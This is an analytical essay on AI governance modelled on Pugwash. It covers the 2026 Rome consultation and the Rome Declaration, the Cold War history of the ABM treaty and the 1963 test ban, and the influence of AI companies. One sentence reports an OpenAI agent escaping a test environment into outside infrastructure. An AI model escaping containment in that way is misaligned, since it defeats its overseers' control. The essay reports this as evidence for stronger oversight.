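If companies now build the most capable AI systems, one response is to invite them. Supporters of this view want to keep the purpose of Pugwash, and often its name, but change who attends. *AI's Pugwash Moment*, published in July 2023 by Anne-Marie Slaughter and Fadi Chehadé, called for a "new Pugwash Movement" for AI. Slaughter is a former director of policy planning at the US State Department. Chehadé ran the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the internet's domain names, from 2012 to 2016. A year after the article, he argued for a small conference of scientists.

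### Slaughter and Chehadé's network

Slaughter and Chehadé wanted leading scientists, technologists, philosophers, ethicists and humanitarians from every continent to agree on a framework for governing AI. They mentioned companies separately, as partners the movement could engage. The participants could build on scores of existing initiatives, such as the AI principles of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. Their main job would be to connect the people behind these efforts, agree on the necessary measures and get governments and others to adopt them.

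The two propose different institutions for different functions. A central hub would track harms from AI by gathering information from many sources, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. Such a hub cannot act quickly on what it learns, so they also want a body that can make decisions and carry them out, such as "a functioning UN Security Council". Regional hubs would spread useful technology. A looser network, modelled on the bodies that run the internet, would harmonise regulation. Each of those bodies has its own task (the World Wide Web Consortium, for example, develops web standards), and engineers, companies and civic groups help write the rules.

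The internet is a weaker precedent than it may seem. Anyone who wants other people to reach their website has to use the same system of names, so a company that ignores ICANN mostly hurts itself, whereas one that ignores a limit on AI may gain an advantage over those that obey it. Slaughter and Chehadé point out that in 2022 Ukrainian officials pressed ICANN to remove Russia's .ru domain from the internet's master directory, and that the authority responsible declined. This is good evidence that such bodies can withstand political pressure. But a body that limits AI would have to stop powerful organisations from doing something they want to do, which is much harder than turning down a request.

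This plan is very different from 22 scientists meeting in private. The Pugwash model depends on scientists changing their minds, whereas the new movement would mostly coordinate rules that others had already drafted. Slaughter and Chehadé also say AI governance must manage geopolitical risks, but they design no separate network for that function, which is the closest to what Pugwash did. Someone could accept their whole plan and still think that American and Chinese scientists need a place to talk privately. Chehadé's later proposal, which excluded commercial interests, suggests that he either changed his mind or regards the small conference as a first step.

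### Pugwash's consultation in Rome

Pugwash has begun to widen its membership. The speakers at Pugwash's *Autonomous Armageddon* (2025), a webinar about AI in nuclear weapons systems, included the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture. That November, at the Pugwash conference in Hiroshima, a working group discussed AI alongside quantum technologies, weapons in space, and chemical and biological weapons. *Working Group 6 Report* (Ibbotson and Bordin, 2025) records a suggestion that Pugwash start dialogues on quantum technologies early and bring the scientists closer to policymakers.

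On 13 July 2026 Pugwash held a one-day workshop in Rome on AI and nuclear weapons with 20 specialists from computer science, physics, international law, geopolitics and industry. Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) gives the range of their views and is explicitly not a consensus statement.

The report largely agrees with the sceptics about how AI differs from nuclear weapons. Traditional arms-control models "cannot be transferred directly" to AI, because AI is a general-purpose technology and private companies do much of the development. Pugwash concludes that a single treaty or institution is unlikely to be enough and that governing AI will probably take several layers of targeted rules, which could range from legally binding bans to export controls, voluntary standards and industry codes. But Pugwash thinks governments could still agree on some basic norms before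 they know how to verify them, above all that AI must never make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

The rules would address the weaponization and application of AI rather than all AI development. Pugwash is most concerned about uses that would leave leaders less time for a nuclear decision, weaken command systems, or help one side destroy the other's nuclear forces. This focus partly answers the objection that AI has too many uses to regulate, since a government can restrict AI in its launch systems without restricting the software that hospitals use. But the report acknowledges that armed forces can adapt civilian systems. A rule that a human must decide could also have little effect, because a commander's approval may be a formality if an AI system has chosen which information he sees and which options he considers.

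Pugwash's main reason for including industry is that each side lacks knowledge the other has. Companies often know little about nuclear weapons, while governments and international organisations need to understand better how companies design and deploy commercial AI. For example, one suggested safeguard is to restrict silent software updates, in which a supplier changes a system without telling its users. A nuclear planner can explain why an unannounced change to a warning system would be dangerous, but the supplier's engineers know how often they make such changes and whether they could stop.

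The report also warns that frontier AI firms increasingly influence how other people understand the threats and which kinds of restraint they consider realistic. A company with a seat at the forum could have the same influence there. Pugwash says all participants welcomed the voices from industry, but people who accept an invitation to a mixed meeting probably favour mixed meetings already.

The report's options for new institutions are an AI security summit, an international organisation to coordinate policy or set standards, and a global industry association for AI safety. These would give companies very different amounts of power. Firms would presumably write the rules in an industry association, whereas governments could run a standards organisation and only consult the firms.

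### The laureates' assembly and the Rome Declaration

A much larger meeting, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on AI and nuclear war, began the next day at Castel Gandolfo, the papal summer residence near Rome. It ran from 14 to 16 July, and Pugwash was one of the organising partners. The assembly had more than 200 participants, including 30 Nobel laureates and laureate organisations, according to Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026). Experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind attended, according to Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026). Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* also mentions religious leaders and AI workers. The first such assembly, held in Chicago a year earlier, was smaller and more specialised, with about 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts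 (Nobel Laureate Assembly, 2025).

The organisers took their inspiration from *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical in which Pope Leo XIV urged people not to leave the main decisions about AI to a technological elite. On the last day the participants announced the Rome Declaration, published as the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). Its six principles are:

1. Disarming the next arms race: governments, AI developers and researchers should act now to share the benefits of AI and hold back from its most destabilising uses.
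2. Responsible development: developers should publish the principles that guide their models' behaviour and be liable if the models depart from them. Nobody should begin fully automated recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement, unless people can monitor it and halt it if necessary.
3. Responsible use: an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and a treaty should prohibit the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems.
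4. Responsible governance: governments, companies and international organisations should make a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development possible, using shared methods of verification and evaluation.
5. Responsible leadership: young people from all regions should receive education and mentoring about these dangers and take part in dealing with them.
6. Nuclear disarmament: governments should negotiate the verifiable elimination of nuclear weapons within an agreed period. In the meantime, nuclear-armed states should lower alert levels and give leaders more time to decide.

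The call for a slowdown is in tension with the advice to concentrate on applications, which came from a consultation Pugwash held the day before the assembly opened. The two are not strictly contradictory, because frontier development is only a small part of all AI development, but they imply different answers about who must attend. In the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), Nikita Gryazin observes that states bear the primary responsibility in nuclear operations because they control the arsenals, doctrine and command systems. Governments could therefore keep AI out of launch decisions whether or not any company agreed, much as they could limit missiles in the Cold War. A slowdown, however, would require the companies themselves to train fewer or less capable models. The case for including companies is therefore stronger if the aim is to limit AI development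 than if it is only to limit what armed forces do with the resulting systems.

Gryazin calls the Declaration a useful starting point whose practical value depends on what follows. He wants governments to turn it into rules, and developers to provide transparency, access for testing, and systems that people can monitor and halt. He thinks a developer's assurances about its models are not enough, and cites the recent case of an OpenAI agent that escaped a test environment and got into outside infrastructure.

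So far there is little sign that the Declaration has changed what governments or companies do. Clarke reports that on 29 July more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that they might be close to automating AI research and asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace it deliberately. This is good evidence that many people inside the companies share the assembly's concern, but not that the assembly persuaded them. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders agreed in November to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. That is far less than the Declaration calls for on disarmament, and nothing connects the agreement to the Declaration.

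British Pugwash has put the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Rome Declaration* (2026) online for anyone to sign. Pugwash itself also works on the subject on a smaller scale. In June it announced a fellow in science and security whose duties include its work on disruptive technologies and strategic stability. Its mission statement lists emerging technologies alongside nuclear weapons, but the next two news items on its home page after the assembly, both from August, are about European security and the treaty banning biological weapons.

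### Candour and authority

The main objection to a broad forum is that it loses the candour of a small private one. Two hundred people cannot get to know one another in three days, and anyone speaking to an audience has to consider how the remark will look in print. Competition makes this worse, because an engineer from an AI company may be reluctant to admit a safety problem in front of engineers from rival companies. Wide membership also weakened Pugwash's own Soviet-American talks, although no companies took part.

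The assembly included closed-door meetings as well as public panels, along with deliberations on drafting the Declaration, according to ANU's *Professor Toni Erskine speaks at Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on AI* (2026). But drafting a joint text encourages people to defend a position rather than explore a problem, and the more varied the group, the more general the text tends to be. The news agency IPS reported that the speakers sometimes differed in their analyses but all agreed that people should neither fear AI nor give it free rein, which hardly anyone would dispute. Gryazin notes for the European Leadership Network that the Chicago declaration had made more specific proposals on human control and decision time. The wider range of participants may have made the Rome text less precise, though the Rome assembly also had a wider subject to cover.

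Supporters of a broad forum reply that a meeting without companies lacks the people who decide. Scientists from two countries might frankly agree that a certain kind of training is too dangerous, but their governments don't do the training. This is a serious problem for the original model, and inviting companies solves it only if the right people come. Researchers can speak frankly but usually can't commit their firms, and chief executives, who can, will speak more carefully because of it. It also matters which companies take part. Leahy runs one, but his presence at a webinar does not bring in the developers of the leading models. Experts from three of those developers attended the assembly that adopted the Declaration, but their attendance does not commit their employers to a slowdown.

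A broad forum can still be small, however. The Rome consultation included industry but had only 20 participants, two fewer than the first Pugwash conference. The argument about candour is a strong objection to the assembly but a much weaker one to a meeting like Rome's, provided that the meeting is private and company staff attend as individuals.

Organizers could also hold several kinds of meeting. The Carnegie Endowment argues that governing AI will require several institutions with different memberships, some restricted to states. Its argument concerns formal governance, but the same reasoning applies to dialogues. A large assembly can draw public attention to a danger, while a small group works out whether a particular safeguard is feasible. In 1957, Pugwash's founders similarly distinguished between conferences and smaller gatherings on immediate political problems. In July 2026, Pugwash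 took part in both kinds of meeting within four days.

A single day in Rome still provides much less contact than the Pugwash model requires. Pugwash gives the professions of the 20 specialists but not their nationalities. A small mixed group would serve the same purpose as the original meetings only if it included engineers and nuclear experts from rival states who kept meeting. It would then have to persuade Chinese and American companies, as well as the two governments, to let company staff talk to each other.

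## How much Pugwash changed government policy

Supporters of all three positions on AI assume that private meetings of scientists once helped to change government policy, though the sceptics add that the circumstances were unusual. The most cited case is the treaty limiting anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which try to destroy incoming nuclear missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it on 26 May 1972. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the treaty allowed each country two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles, with at most 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area each, and the United States withdrew in June 2002, ending the treaty.

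The treaty needs explaining because both governments gave up a chance to protect their own people. The Soviet Union had already begun to build a defence around Moscow and, according to the former Soviet negotiator Nazarkin (2021), held that defence was moral and offence immoral. He writes that the American arguments eventually reached Soviet leaders. How far the treaty supports the Pugwash model depends on whether scientists carried those arguments to Moscow and whether the leaders signed because of them.

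### The argument against missile defence

American scientists argued that a missile defence can leave a country worse off even if it partly works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country builds 200 interceptors, each able to stop one warhead, and expects 30 per cent of them to work, stopping 60 warheads. Its rival cannot test the interceptors and has to plan for a bad case, so it assumes that 90 per cent will work and adds 180 warheads to compensate. If the builder's estimate was right, the interceptors stop only 60 warheads, and 120 more get through than if nobody had built a defence.

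The extra damage depends on the gap between how well the rival fears the defence will work and how well it does work: 200 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 120. If the rival's estimate is correct, both sides have spent a great deal of money and nothing else has changed. The builder gains only if the defence works better than the rival feared, or if the rival cannot afford to respond. This part of the argument concerns arms-race stability, a state in which neither side gains by building more weapons.

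The other part concerns crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first. Sixty working interceptors would make little difference against an attack by 1,000 warheads. But a country that had just lost most of its missiles in a surprise attack might have only 80 warheads left to fire back, and the same interceptors could stop most of those. In a crisis, each side would then have a reason to strike first and a reason to suspect the other was about to.

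A weak defence could also make disarmament harder. Jerome Wiesner favoured cutting each side to between 100 and 200 missiles, enough to deter an attack. In the example above, a country with 200 single-warhead missiles would have to plan on only 20 getting past the interceptors, so it would probably refuse to go that low. Wiesner thought missile defence would become reassuring only if both countries gave up all their nuclear weapons, because it could then stop a few that somebody had hidden.

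Some people found it odd that a weapon could be both useless and dangerous. In FAS (1985), the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, Richard Garwin replied by comparing such a weapon to a toy pistol pointed at a security guard, which cannot fire but could get its holder shot.

There is good evidence that planners reacted this way. At a private meeting in Moscow in December 1967, the American weapons analyst George Rathjens told Soviet scientists that the United States was putting several warheads on each of its new missiles in response to Soviet missile defence. He said this was perhaps an overreaction. The Americans didn't know whether one Soviet system, the Tallinn line, could stop missiles or only bombers, and Rathjens expected his government to assume it could stop both. Soviet defences also became targets themselves, as American war plans called for massive nuclear strikes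 on ABM sites at the start of a general war, according to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017).

The Soviet participants had reasonable objections. Anatoly Blagonravov, an aerospace engineer, replied that engineers would go on improving the range, accuracy and power of missiles whether or not anyone built defences, though he accepted that defences could affect the number of missiles. Alexander Shchukin, a radio engineer, objected to the American idea of a "thin" defence, one too small to upset the balance. He called it a cobweb, because a defence that small would not stop a missile attack either.

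### From American scientists to Soviet leaders

Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) gives the fullest account of how this argument spread. Like von Hippel, he says it passed from American scientists to Soviet scientists and then to Soviet leaders. He adds that some of the persuasion took place at smaller meetings that grew out of Pugwash, and that the leaders accepted limits largely because of the scientists' argument.

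The evidence weakens at each step. Nobody disputes that the Americans arrived at the argument on their own. The evidence that they persuaded Soviet scientists is one well-attested change of mind. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings with Americans. Two Americans who met him before and after the change credited those meetings with it.

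Soviet participants could also reach decision-makers through personal and institutional ties to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, Alexei Kosygin, the prime minister, and members of the commission that dealt with arms control. Some worked under senior scientists whom the leaders respected. The government also monitored the meetings. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on ABM systems and a Soviet military official opposed them, and news of the disagreement reached political leaders. Evangelista suggests that a KGB agent among the participants could have reported to the leadership directly. But hardly any record survives of a scientist urging a Soviet leader to accept limits.

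For the last step, Evangelista relies partly on statements by Soviet officials, who came to give the strategic argument as their reason for limiting defences, both in public and in private talks with the Americans. The officials may have believed it, or they may have used the Americans' own terms to signal that they were ready to negotiate.

Rani Martin examined this account in a 2022 case study of unofficial diplomacy. She divided the argument for such meetings into six claims and asked how far the ABM Treaty supports each.

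| Claim | Martin's verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The meetings produce new policy ideas | No positive evidence | The Americans brought an argument they already had |
| They change what participants want | Strong evidence | At least one important Soviet scientist changed his mind |
| The change would not have happened otherwise | Weak evidence | The two sides had few other ways to talk, but some Soviet citizens reached the same view by reading and thinking |
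| Participants pass their views on and so change policy | Weak evidence | Soviet scientists had access to leaders, but little is known about what they told them |
| Participants share information and build relationships | Strong evidence for relationships, none for information | Scientists came to trust one another, but governments did not use the meetings to exchange plans |
| Participants advance solutions that suit both sides | Weak evidence | The treaty improved relations but probably did little to slow the arms race |

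Martin took most of her evidence from Evangelista's book, so her study does not independently confirm his, but it is a useful test of his reasoning. They disagree mainly about the Soviet leaders' motives. Martin thinks two explanations are about equally likely. In the first, all the leaders' technical advisers had concluded that missile defence would not work, so the leaders could have an arms-control success while giving up almost nothing. They would have signed regardless of their views on strategic stability. In the second, which is Evangelista's, some advisers were still optimistic about the technology. The leaders would then have been giving up something that might work, and only the argument about stability gave them a good enough reason to sign.

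If the two explanations are equally likely, the chance that scientists' arguments were decisive is about one half. The chance that Pugwash was decisive must be lower, because Soviet leaders heard the same argument from American officials before and during the negotiations. Martin's partial answer is that Soviet scientists personally knew the Americans who explained why limits would serve Soviet interests, and so had more reason to believe them than Soviet leaders had to believe American officials.

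Two readers who commented on the study raised good objections. One asked how Martin could call the decision a toss-up and also describe Pugwash as proof that such meetings can have very large effects, and he suggested that she give probabilities. The other, a doctoral student in the history of arms control, asked whether she meant that the meetings were necessary for the treaty or only that they helped. He also warned against choosing a case because it had succeeded.

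Martin replied that she was studying only what such meetings can achieve at their best. On the other question, she said Pugwash was probably necessary for the Soviet side to propose extensive limits and to be enthusiastic about them, but not for the treaty itself, since Soviet negotiators might have accepted an American proposal anyway. She thought this unlikely and called Pugwash's contribution very significant, a more confident judgment than the one in her study.

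The course of the negotiations supports part of her answer. According to NTI, the United States proposed strict ABM limits in 1967, but the Soviet Union declined to discuss them unless the talks also covered offensive weapons. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union wanted a treaty on ABM systems alone, and the United States insisted on limiting offensive weapons too. Soviet leaders had clearly become keen on limiting defences, but it was the United States that first proposed, in 1970, to allow only the defence of capitals, and the Soviet Union accepted. The change in the Soviet position is consistent with Evangelista's explanation, but it is equally consistent with Soviet leaders having lost faith in their own system and fearing that the Americans would build a better one.

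### The smaller meetings

Much of the persuasion took place outside the main conferences. Garwin recalls that the wide membership of Pugwash diluted the discussions between Americans and Soviets, so a smaller group, the Soviet-American Disarmament Study group (SADS), began to meet alongside it. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *RG XXI-B*, a guide to the group's papers, dates the first efforts to organise it to 1961. Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist, became chairman in 1963, when the Ford Foundation began funding the group, and led it until it ended in 1975.

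Pugwash still deserves some of the credit. Before 1957 American and Soviet scientists had almost no chance to discuss nuclear policy with each other, and the conferences let them find out whom they could talk to. In the argument about missile defence, though, the conferences mainly served to bring the smaller group together.

The Moscow meeting where Rathjens spoke was a SADS meeting, held from 28 to 30 December 1967. A detailed American record of it survives as *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*. The Soviet invitation had specifically mentioned the ABM race, according to an American intelligence report, *Soviets Invite US Scientists to Arms Control Meeting* (1967). Three weeks before the meeting, Doty (1967) sent his Soviet counterpart, Mikhail Millionshchikov, a summary of American concerns and a list of questions.

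Many of the participants had close ties to government. National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* lists seven Americans, among them a serving member of the President's Science Advisory Committee, two former members (including Wiesner, who had chaired it), and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and White House consultant. On the Soviet side, Shchukin was a lieutenant general and deputy chief of the commission that ran the arms industry, and he later joined the Soviet delegation to the official talks. The observers included a general who was first deputy defence minister, another from the General Staff who was responsible for arms control, and a KGB colonel. The Soviet leadership could therefore learn what the Americans thought from its own officials, without waiting for a scientist to raise the subject.

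The record does not fully fit the story that Americans taught and Soviets learned. Millionshchikov, who chaired the Soviet Pugwash committee and is presumably the delegation head who changed his mind in 1964, recalled hearing the American engineer Jack Ruina argue that year for a ban on defences. He said the Soviet side had not thought the idea worth analysing. It assumed that nobody could ban defences without also limiting offensive weapons, and it could not put the proposal to a public that remembered the Second World War. He said the Americans had since changed their views and were willing to discuss defences and offensive weapons together. Shchukin and the historian Vladimir Khvostov also welcomed the change.

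Wiesner partly accepted this. He said the Americans had only begun to assess missile defence in 1964, and that both sides now agreed they must discuss defensive and offensive weapons together. The governments resolved their disagreement in the same way, by deciding to negotiate on both together, which Nazarkin describes as a compromise. So each side seems to have influenced the other, which makes a better case for the meetings than one-way influence would.

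The Soviet position had also changed. In 1964 the Soviet scientists would not consider limiting defences, but the agenda Millionshchikov proposed in 1967 included ways of reducing ABM systems and keeping them thin. Because two generals and a KGB colonel were listening, he had good reason to describe this as a change on the American side. His account may understate how far the Soviet scientists had moved, but it suggests that they were less fully converted in 1964 than the Americans remembered.

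The meeting also shows how fragile the contact was. Doty opened by regretting that the two sides had been unable to stay in close touch for three years. Discussion of the Vietnam War took up nearly all of the second day and part of the third. The physicist Peter Kapitsa called the war a great gulf between them, and Millionshchikov said he could not imagine an arms agreement while it might lead to a military confrontation. By the end, the group had drawn up about a dozen questions for further study but had not agreed on the answers. The questions included how to limit ABM systems, compare interceptors with offensive missiles, and check that both sides kept an agreement.

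American officials had wanted something more modest. *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967) records that several from the State Department and the government's arms control agency briefed the scientists on 5 December. The United States had already proposed official talks and was waiting for the Soviets to suggest a date. Nearly all the scientists thought they could help most by getting the Soviets to come, and Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official, urged the same thing. In Moscow, Wiesner told the Soviets that his government was ready to talk, and suggested that both groups write to their governments to recommend talks.

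The two governments announced on 1 July 1968 that they would hold talks. SADS may have helped to bring this about, or Moscow may have been ready anyway. Unredacted says the Soviet Union wanted to avoid competition over missile defence because it threatened to worsen the existing race in offensive missiles. This is the scientists' argument about arms races, but Soviet military planners may have reached it on their own, since they could see that the Americans were adding warheads.

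### The 1963 test ban

People also credit Pugwash with a part in the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which signed it, had originally wanted to ban all tests, but they could not agree on how to detect underground explosions. Because a small explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but Soviet leaders regarded inspectors as spies.

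American and Soviet scientists jointly proposed sealed seismic detectors at a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962. These automatic stations would record tremors from close by, and the host country could not alter the readings without breaking the seal. The better data would leave fewer suspicious tremors for inspectors to investigate.

The proposal reached Nikita Khrushchev, then the Soviet leader, who in December offered President Kennedy three such stations on Soviet soil and two or three inspections a year. This was a real concession, because his government had been refusing all inspections. But the Americans wanted eight to ten inspections, and would later go no lower than seven. Khrushchev thought American negotiators had already hinted that they would accept two or three, which the Americans denied. Informal talk between officials had probably made matters worse, since he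 felt he had hurt himself politically at home by making an offer that Washington then rejected.

The three governments avoided the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. Other kinds of test could be detected from outside the testing country's borders, so the treaty needed neither inspectors nor sealed stations. The agreement for which Pugwash receives credit therefore did not include the idea that came out of Pugwash. That idea may have helped keep the negotiations going through a difficult winter, but the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had given Kennedy and Khrushchev another reason to want an agreement.

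Martin found no evidence that the ABM discussions produced new ideas, but the sealed stations were a new idea, or at least one that scientists from both countries worked out together, and a head of government took it up within three months. The scientists could not settle how many inspections were enough. That depended partly on seismology and partly on how much cheating the American Senate would risk and how much spying Soviet leaders would tolerate.

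Participants did not count the partial test ban treaty as a success for their proposals. At the Moscow meeting, the geochemist Alexander Vinogradov complained that governments had not implemented a single Pugwash proposal, and gave as examples the complete test ban and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which was still under negotiation. His colleague Lev Artsimovich thought that the partial ban had at least improved relations. The American chemist Franklin Long credited the technical groundwork to a committee of experts, presumably the government-appointed one that met in Geneva in 1958.

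### Why historians doubt the larger claims

Pugwash often discussed measures before governments adopted them. This does not establish influence, as its supporters suggest, because scientists who discuss every plausible form of arms control will have discussed any that governments later adopt. Showing influence requires evidence of what leaders thought and why, and documents are scarce on the Soviet side. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an article on the motives behind the ABM Treaty, makes the general point that historians struggle to judge negotiations for this reason. Alison Kraft and Carola Sachse leave the question of Pugwash's influence open.

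Suspicion of communism in Washington limited what the American participants could achieve, an effect the historian Paul Rubinson has studied. The clearest example is the Johnson administration's avoidance of the conferences. Yet the administration briefed the SADS group in 1967 and hoped to benefit from its trip. It seems to have objected to being seen with Pugwash rather than to talking to Soviet scientists. Kohler advised the group to have no formal link with the American embassy in Moscow, even to get an interpreter.

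Officials also decided what the scientists could bring. The group wondered whether it could give the Soviets the results of American seismic research near the Kurile Islands, off the Soviet Pacific coast. Kohler thought this was a bad idea and wanted the data to go through official channels first. But he agreed to try to have it delivered before the trip, so that the scientists could use it to ask for similar exchanges. The scientists were useful to the government partly because they did not represent it, but they followed its instructions on matters like this.

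American leaders had their own reasons for signing the ABM Treaty. The National Security Archive finds that Nixon's senior officials valued it because it could check the growth of the Soviet nuclear threat. *The Purposes of Arms Control* argues that the administration brought together people who wanted disarmament, others who wanted stability, and others who wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union. If that is right, the scientists' argument was one of several that led to the treaty, and the signing does not show that either government believed that argument.

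Kissinger sat with Doty and Wiesner in Moscow, and when he became national security adviser a year later, Doty led a group of scientists who advised him. Garwin, a member of the group, recalls that they held security clearances and briefed Kissinger. The scientists had unusually close access for outsiders. Kissinger then negotiated the treaty, but by 1985, according to FAS, he was mocking the claim that a defence could be both ineffective and destabilising. FAS remarked in its newsletter that he had apparently forgotten why he had negotiated the limits.

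American scientists had spent nearly twenty years explaining to Soviet scientists why building a defence against ballistic missiles would be a mistake. The Soviet scientists had taken the argument seriously, and Garwin recalls their surprise when President Reagan announced in March 1983 that the United States would try to build one. The Americans had no doubt been sincere, but they could not speak for a president who had not taken part in the discussions. Through a private channel, each side can learn what well-informed people on the other side think, but participants may easily mistake this for what the other government will do.

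Martin also doubts that the treaty did much to restrain the arms race, since the Soviet arsenal kept growing quickly after 1972 and neither country was about to deploy a defence that could stop a full attack. She thinks it was valuable mostly because it improved relations and led the two governments to accept, at least outwardly, the same ideas about deterrence, which made later agreements easier. The doctoral student who commented on her study wondered why so much research is about the limits on defences when the limits on offensive missiles, agreed on the same day, may have mattered more. Martin thinks Pugwash had very little influence on the offensive limits.

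### Which features did the work

Access to government was probably the most important feature. The Soviet scientists worked for a state in which a few men could settle the matter, and several of them knew those men or worked for people who did. The Americans who mattered were advisers with security clearances. If either group had been equally brilliant physicists without such connections, the two sides might have persuaded each other just as well, but this probably would not have affected the treaty. Martin draws the same conclusion and warns that the case is weak evidence about meetings whose participants lack such access.

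Repeated contact in small groups also mattered, because Soviet scientists did not accept the argument when they first heard it. They needed to question the Americans and satisfy themselves that this was not a trick to stop the Soviet Union from finishing a defence it had already begun. It is less clear how much contact is enough, since the Soviet position on missile defence shifted between 1964 and 1967, when the group had no close contact.

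The argument itself also helped, because it appealed to Soviet self-interest and did not require leaders to trust the United States. Wiesner made a similar point in Moscow, warning that it would be irresponsible to rest a country's security on trust alone. The scientists' friendships got the argument a fair hearing, but there is no sign that they made either government more confident that the other would keep its word. To check compliance, the treaty relied on each side's own means of observation, such as satellites.

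Timing mattered at least as much. Soviet leaders wanted an arms-control agreement with the United States, their defence was not going well, and the Americans had already offered to negotiate. The scientists were recommending something their leaders had several other reasons to do. In 1962, by contrast, the scientists had a good technical idea and a receptive Soviet leader, but the two governments still disagreed too much about inspections. People usually explain the success of Pugwash by four conditions of Cold War politics, which do not include the willingness of leaders at the right moment.

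Some of Pugwash's better-known features seem to have contributed less. Participants from many countries gave the conferences legitimacy, but they got in the way of discussion between the United States and the Soviet Union, the two countries that had to agree. Independence from government was useful as a formal claim. Doty was careful to say in Moscow that he and his colleagues were there as individuals, but in the same speech he assured the Soviets that the group's views on the strategic balance were close to the administration's and that it had good contacts there. An American without such contacts could have spoken more freely, but the Soviets would have had much less reason to listen.

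Scientific standing could get a participant in to see a leader, but he would then have to defend what he recommended. Millionshchikov told the Americans that their questions about limiting offence and defence were not yet ready for his government. If he took them to a leader, he said, he would be examined like a student, and he did not want to be asked things he could not answer.

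## Whether scientists can influence technology built by private companies

Millionshchikov expected hard questions from any Soviet leader he approached, but a leader he convinced could have stopped the missile defence with an order. The head of an AI company can also cancel a model with an order, but cannot prevent rivals from releasing a similar one a few months later. Two of the conditions behind Pugwash, that the experts formed a small community and that governments held the knowledge, therefore need testing together. In AI, the same few companies employ many of the experts, hold most of the knowledge and compete with one another.

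### A large field with few decision-makers

AI is too large a field for anyone to gather its leading members in a village. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signatures on the AI employees' letter of the same name, listed 1,134 names on 28 July 2026. That is more than twice the number of scientists who attended Pugwash conferences in their first ten years.

AI development is much more concentrated. Wilkinson and colleagues write that the United States and China together outspend the rest of the world on AI. Reported private investment in the United States reached $110 billion, while Chinese investment was set to reach $98 billion in 2025. The two figures may not cover the same kinds of spending, so they give only a rough idea of scale. Within the United States, the July letter's signatories worked mainly for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to The Next Web's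 *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

Perhaps half a dozen chief executives therefore decide when to train and release the most capable American models. One of them, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, has said he is uncomfortable with how suddenly and accidentally this power became concentrated (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*).

Several of these people are scientists themselves. Amodei began his career as a biologist, and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, is chief scientist of Google's parent company. Amodei and two of Anthropic's other founders signed the July letter. The Soviet scientists had to explain their argument to leaders who knew little physics, but the leader of an AI company may have made the argument first. If such a leader still says he cannot slow down alone, a better explanation of the danger will not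 help him much.

### Independent advisers and employees with shares

Paul Doty's security clearance gave him access to some of his government's secrets, but his Harvard salary did not depend on whether anyone built a missile defence. Researchers at frontier AI companies have access to their employers' secrets through their jobs, and they usually receive part of their pay in shares, whose value depends on the company's prospects. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record, which raised $81 billion, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Its employees can now check the company's share price every day.

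Some researchers speak out anyway. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. He has warned that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to Anderson Morris's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development*. But researchers who resign lose access to the newest models, and that access is much of what made their opinions valuable at a meeting.

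Confidentiality is a further obstacle. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone outside the companies. The Hill reported that six of the 13 stayed anonymous. In July 2026, nearly a quarter of the first 1,134 signatories (267) were anonymous, although they were asking for government help rather than accusing their employers. They may have had many reasons, but this suggests that some employees are nervous about openly saying even what their chief executives say.

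Scientists could take part in Pugwash meetings even if they worked for the institutions they hoped to influence or had to keep secrets. The Soviet participants worked for the state, and a KGB colonel listened to them in Moscow. The Americans could not disclose classified information, but they could argue against missile defence without it. An AI researcher could likewise explain why a certain kind of test is unreliable without revealing how their company trains its models.

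Independent advisers who can check what insiders say are harder to replace. Wilkinson and colleagues note that private companies control most of the data on what AI systems can do and how they fail. An official who hears that a model is dangerous or safe often has to ask the company that built it whether this is true. In July, Pugwash described governments as dependent on private systems, which gives officials a reason not to press their suppliers too hard.

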